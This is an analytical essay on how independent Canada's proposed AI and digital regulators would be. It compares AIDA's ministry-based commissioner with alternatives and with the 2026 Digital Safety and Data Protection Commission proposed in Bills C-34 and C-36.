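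The government appears to have made its fullest case for the arrangement in writing. Mark Schaan, a senior assistant deputy minister at ISED, testified on 15 April 2024 that his team was responsible for drafting the bill with the justice department, while ministers and cabinet had set its objectives (openparliament.ca). Schaan ran the Strategy and Innovation Policy Sector, so the part of ISED concerned with innovation policy had designed the regulator. That helps explain why its officials saw closeness to policy as an advantage. It does not make the design bad, and those officials probably knew more about AI than most of the government did.

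### Two other commissioners inside departments

The closest precedent is the Commissioner of Competition, who heads the Competition Bureau, which is part of ISED and investigates companies. The bureau shows that an enforcement agency can exist inside a department that promotes business. AIDA would have given its Commissioner more freedom on one point. The Competition Act lets the minister direct the Commissioner of Competition to open an inquiry, while section 15.1 of AIDA would have let the AI and Data Commissioner refuse if there were no grounds.

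The comparison with the Commissioner of Competition fails on appointment and remedies. Cabinet appoints that commissioner, so the industry minister cannot choose or replace the commissioner alone. To stop a merger or an abuse of market power, the bureau generally has to persuade the Competition Tribunal, a separate body that hears both sides. AIDA would have given the equivalent decision to the minister. The precedent therefore supports placing an investigator in ISED, but not letting the minister decide the cases.

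Not everyone was happy with the competition model. Answering Brian Masse, a committee witness quoted on openparliament.ca saw "a natural tension" in having ISED do the AI work and said a similar tension was playing out on the competition side. The witness wanted the AI and Data Commissioner to have a stronger and more independent mandate.

The other example is the foreign influence commissioner, who would oversee a public register of people who try to influence Canadian politics for foreign states. The government proposed that post in 2024, after the AIDA amendments, so it is more a parallel than a precedent. A speaker explaining the bill to parliamentarians, as recorded on openparliament.ca, said that the commissioner would sit in the Department of Public Safety but act independently, making their own decisions and writing their own reports. The commissioner would sit there because they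 would need secret intelligence from the police and the security service, and the department already had the legal authority and secure facilities to share it.

This is another example of functional separation, which suggests that the government considered the idea workable and had not invented it just to rescue AIDA. The reason for it applies only partly to AIDA. ISED had people who understood AI, but an outside regulator could have hired some of them or asked for their advice, which is much easier than building a second secure intelligence system.

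ISED had a legal duty to help Canadian industry, including the companies that the AI and Data Commissioner would have investigated, whereas Public Safety has no mandate to help foreign states influence Canadian politics. Yet the foreign influence commissioner got the stronger legal protection, a cabinet appointment for a fixed term.

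## The alternatives, and the regulator proposed in 2026

Many of AIDA's critics wanted more protection than a fixed-term cabinet appointment. Some asked for an officer of Parliament, others for a separate agency or a bigger role for the Privacy Commissioner. When the government returned to the subject in June 2026, it proposed a separate agency, a commission with five cabinet appointees. The commission would take over part of the Privacy Commissioner's work but regulate only some kinds of AI.

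### An officer of Parliament

Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) published the most complete plan five months after the bill, in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*. They recommended making the Commissioner an independent agent of Parliament and having an independent tribunal impose penalties, set out good auditing practice and enforce the law.

Under this plan, an official whom the industry minister could neither choose nor dismiss would have investigated the company whose hiring software marks down women. A tribunal would have decided whether to punish the company, and the minister would have had no part in the case. But the plan is vague about how the Commissioner and the tribunal would have shared the work. A tribunal that writes auditing standards and enforces the law is partly a regulator, and companies could reasonably have complained that it was judging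 breaches of its own rules.

Tessono and colleagues also worried about independence from companies. The 2022 text let a company under audit choose and pay its own auditor. They cited a two-year study of environmental audits, which found that auditors were more accurate when paid from a common pool than when paid by the firm they were auditing. Moving the Commissioner out of ISED would not have fixed this problem, but the November 2023 amendments partly fixed it by letting the Commissioner conduct audits directly.

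Brian Masse raised the idea of an officer of Parliament at the Industry Committee's meeting 96, when he asked about a commissioner like the Auditor General. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #96 for Industry, Science and Technology*, David Young answered that Parliament should appoint the Commissioner. Alexander Jarvie called some independence from the ministry "imperative" and thought a parliamentary officer would be a good way to achieve it, "as long as it's at arm's length in some way". He seems to have cared more about that independence than about the exact form of the office.

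Masse then asked whether the committee could write such an office into the existing bill. Both men thought so, though Jarvie said he would have to do his own legal analysis. But opposition MPs would probably have struggled to create one without the minister's help, because a new office needs money and only the government can propose new public spending in Canada.

Making the commissioner an officer of Parliament would have had drawbacks too. No minister would have had to answer to MPs for the officer's mistakes, and the officer would have been further from the people drafting AIDA's regulations. These drawbacks seem tolerable for someone who investigates companies, but they are more serious for someone who also has to coordinate the health, transport and banking regulators, because departments can ignore an outsider more easily than a colleague.

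### A separate agency, or the Privacy Commissioner

CIPPIC, a public interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, asked for an independent regulator outside ISED. Its report, *Planned Obsolescence* (Liauw and Krishnamurthy, 2023), relied on the same OECD guidance as the joint letter. The guidance favours a structurally separate regulator at arm's length from government, and the clinic thought this separation mattered even more where the government has a stake in the industry.

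The clinic's model was the Privacy Commissioner, who reports directly to Parliament. But it recommended an "independent and/or external regulatory body", which could also describe an ordinary agency that reports through a minister and has members appointed by cabinet. It did not specify a term of office, a budget or a procedure for removal.

Liauw and Krishnamurthy also wanted Canada to follow the European Union, whose AI Act was then a draft. By their account, the European board would mainly advise, and each member state would name an authority to enforce the law. That is a precedent for a designated regulator, but it does not show that the regulator must be outside a ministry.

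A separate agency would have come closest to Yoshua Bengio's wish for a body outside any single ministry. It would have needed its own managers, offices and specialists, and a minister would still have had to present its budget to Parliament. Companies would also have had to deal with it in addition to the Privacy Commissioner and industry-specific regulators.

Putting the Privacy Commissioner in charge of AIDA would have avoided most of that expense. Tessono and colleagues described this as one of three routes to independent oversight, along with creating a new tribunal to run AIDA and extending the privacy tribunal that Bill C-27 already proposed. They wanted the Privacy Commissioner to change from an ombudsman into a regulator who could check companies' compliance without waiting for a complaint. They compared this to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, which investigates and coordinates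 recalls when a product causes a salmonella outbreak. That agency answers to a minister, so the comparison supports strong powers more than it supports independence.

The Privacy Commissioner already had legal protection from ministers and a staff who understood data. But AI can injure people or cost them money without misusing personal information. An office built around privacy would have had to learn about medical devices and industrial machinery, or might have neglected them.

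Extending the privacy tribunal would have avoided setting up two bodies for overlapping problems. Scott Lamb, another lawyer at meeting 96, supported a separate tribunal for privacy cases despite the Privacy Commissioner's misgivings, because he thought it would help the law develop. But a tribunal adds a stage to each case, and it can only decide cases that somebody brings to it.

### The commission in Bills C-34 and C-36

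The government introduced *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. It would regulate social media and AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission of Canada to enforce the rules. *Bill C-36* (2026), introduced on 15 June, would replace the private-sector privacy law and rename that commission the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. This would be its legal name if Parliament passes both bills, though press reports have used others, such as "Canadian Digital Safety Commission" in BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*.

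Cabinet would appoint five full-time members for renewable terms of up to five years. If only C-34 passed, the number of members would be between three and five. Cabinet would also choose the chairperson and set the members' pay. Neither house of Parliament would have to approve the appointments. Cabinet could remove a member only for cause, though it could suspend one with pay in exceptional circumstances, such as an allegation of serious misconduct.

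A minister who disliked an investigation could therefore not simply name somebody else, as AIDA would have allowed. But members who wanted a second term would depend on cabinet for it, which might make them more cautious near the end of their first. The Commission's early days could also be awkward, because the chairperson alone could use all of its powers under the digital safety law until there were two other members.

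The chairperson would hire the Commission's own staff. Cabinet could make the regulated services pay for the Commission's digital safety work, and the Commission could spend that money in the year it received it or the next. This would give the Commission some protection against a government that wanted to cut its funding, but cabinet would decide whether to charge the services and how much.

The Commission would send its annual report to a minister, who would have to put it before both houses within 15 sitting days. The minister could require the report to cover particular points about the digital safety law, and could ask for further reports, which would also go to Parliament. Cabinet could require the Commission to hold hearings or write reports on anything within its digital safety mandate. The minister could also demand non-personal information relevant to making regulations or keeping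 the law up to date.

None of these powers would let a minister decide a case. However, the minister could keep the Commission out of a whole category of online services, because the Commission could recommend extending the law to a new category only after the minister had directed it to study those services.

The Commission would also have far more power than AIDA's Commissioner to make companies change their practices. According to The Canadian Press' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026), it could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue. It would write many of the detailed rules, such as which child-protection features services must include. Cabinet would still decide when the law took effect and how many users a service needed to be covered.

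Privacy cases would follow a different procedure. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), a review of the bill's effects on constitutional rights, explains that one of the five members would become the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. The Commissioner would investigate complaints, audit companies and issue notices of contravention that could include penalties and orders. The wider Commission would review those notices, and companies could appeal certain decisions to the Federal Court. The reviewers would therefore be the investigator's colleagues, whereas Bill C-27 would have used a separate tribunal.

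The table compares the designs using the five tests of independence. Tessono and colleagues did not set out terms for an officer of Parliament, so the table uses the Privacy Commissioner's terms for that design.

| Design | Appointment | Removal | Budget | Reports to | Main decisions it could make alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA's Commissioner, as amended in 2023 | Minister, from the department's officials | Minister, presumably at will | Department's funds | The public, yearly | Whether and how to audit |
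| New officer of Parliament, with a tribunal | Cabinet, with both houses' approval | Cabinet, for cause and at both houses' request | Spending estimates | Parliament | Investigations; the tribunal would impose penalties |
| CIPPIC's separate regulator | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Parliament, if it followed the Privacy Commissioner's model | Administration and enforcement of AIDA |
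| Privacy Commissioner as AI regulator | Cabinet, with both houses' approval | Cabinet, for cause and at both houses' request | Spending estimates | Parliament | Investigations and, with new powers, orders |
| Commission proposed in 2026 | Cabinet | Cabinet, for cause | Public funds and possibly fees from companies | Parliament, through a minister | Investigations, orders, penalties and many regulations |

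The commission proposed in 2026 would be much more independent than AIDA's Commissioner in its appointment, removal and remedies. But for privacy, it would replace an officer of Parliament with cabinet appointees. It would also be more powerful than the office it replaced, which Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* describes as largely an ombudsman. The government could have added that power without giving up independence, since Bill C-27 would have let the Privacy Commissioner make orders.

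### Which minister?

OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* campaign revives the old complaint about a minister who both promotes and regulates an industry. OpenMedia tells supporters that the Commission would report directly to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, whose job includes attracting foreign AI investors.

The bills do not require this. Bill C-34 would let cabinet make any minister responsible for the digital safety law, with the Minister of Canadian Heritage as the default. It also lists the Commission under the heritage minister for financial purposes, and C-36 does not change that. Cabinet could still choose Solomon. He introduced the privacy bill and is also responsible for the federal economic development agency for southern Ontario, so OpenMedia's worry is reasonable, even though it presented a possibility as a fact. Whichever minister was responsible would have much less control over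 the Commission than the industry minister would have had over AIDA's Commissioner.

The Government of Canada (2026) has praised the Commission's "dual mandate", but in a different sense, meaning that one body would handle both online safety and privacy. It said this would make regulation more coherent on questions such as checking users' ages. Those two jobs can conflict, since an age check may involve collecting a passport or a face scan, but neither job is to help AI companies grow.

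To address such conflicts, C-34 on its own would require the Commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner before issuing rules or guidelines on age checks, and to explain any recommendation it rejected. Bill C-36 would repeal that duty. This makes sense if privacy experts are now inside the Commission, but the five members would then settle disagreements among themselves, and no outside office could demand reasons.

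### The AI that the bills cover

The Commission would not be a general AI regulator. Bill C-34 would cover a chatbot only if the public in Canada can use it online, it converses in a humanlike way, and people could use it to simulate a lasting relationship, such as friendship or therapy. Because this depends on what a chatbot can do, the bill would probably cover general assistants as well as companion apps, provided they have enough users or cabinet designates them as a significant risk. Cabinet could exempt systems that serve only a particular purpose.

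Companies that run these chatbots would have to reduce the risk of the chatbots giving users harmful content, such as messages encouraging a child to self-harm. They would also need measures to intervene in crises and to counter certain harmful behaviour by the chatbots. Social media companies would have to label some AI-generated content. The privacy bill would add a duty to be open about using automated systems for significant decisions about people.

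Neither bill replaces the core of AIDA: the general duty to find and reduce the risks of high-impact systems, the power to halt any such system that poses a serious and imminent danger, and the crime of recklessly releasing an AI system that causes serious harm. Gowling WLG, a law firm, notes that C-36 contains no standalone AI statute. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* explains that the government's 2026 AI strategy had already signalled a preference for targeted laws.

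A lender that used AI to reject loan applications would have to be open about it under the privacy bill, but would not have AIDA's duty to look for and reduce biased output. A company selling faulty AI software for industrial machinery could fall outside both bills if the software used no personal information. Other laws, such as those on workplace safety, might still apply.

### Independence and breadth

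Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has been the Commission's most persistent critic. He makes two complaints, the first about independence. On the day the government introduced C-36, Geist (2026) wrote that ending an agent of Parliament's decades-long role in private-sector privacy enforcement required extended public consultation. David Loukidelis, British Columbia's privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010, joined him on the Law Bytes episode *David Loukidelis on Why Stripping Privacy Enforcement from Canada’s Privacy Commissioner*, whose full title calls the change "unnecessarily risky policy".

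Teresa Scassa suggested to The Canadian Press that the Privacy Commissioner's status as an independent agent of Parliament probably concerned the government. If she is right, the loss of independence was part of the reason for the move. That reason could be legitimate, since a government might think a minister should answer for a body that can write rules and impose large penalties. ISED made a similar argument for AIDA. Scassa also thought the government saw overlaps between different kinds of digital regulation and wanted to handle them in one place.

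Geist's second complaint is that the Commission would have too much to do and too much power. He calls it a "digital super-regulator" because the same five people would oversee online speech on the largest platforms and how organisations across the country handle personal information. They would write standards, investigate, hold hearings and decide cases. This complaint would apply equally if Parliament appointed all five. A body that does all of these jobs can make more mistakes, and better protection from ministers would make some of those mistakes harder to correct.

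Heidi Tworek, who teaches history and public policy at the University of British Columbia, told The Canadian Press that other countries keep their privacy and online safety regulators separate. She added that Australia already had a safety commission when it banned children under 16 from social media, while Canada would be setting up its regulator while implementing the new law. Officials expect setting up the Commission to take about 18 months.

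Florian Martin-Bariteau, who holds a research chair in technology and society at the University of Ottawa, favours strong regulators but called this merger a big mistake. He thought the two laws followed different logics and that the Privacy Commissioner's office was doing well. Taylor Owen of McGill University was not sure that "super-regulator" was an insult. He thought a powerful regulator might be what Canada needed to deal with the world's most powerful companies. His argument is a fairly good answer to the complaint about power, but it does not justify letting cabinet alone choose the people who hold that power.

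The House of Commons began debating C-34 on 21 October 2026. By 5 November, according to Geist, the bill was before the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November. C-36 has moved more slowly. Parliament of Canada's official record, *C-36* (2026), showed no second-reading debate by late July. If Parliament passed only C-34, Canada would get a separate regulator for chatbots and social media, and the Privacy Commissioner would keep responsibility for private-sector privacy.
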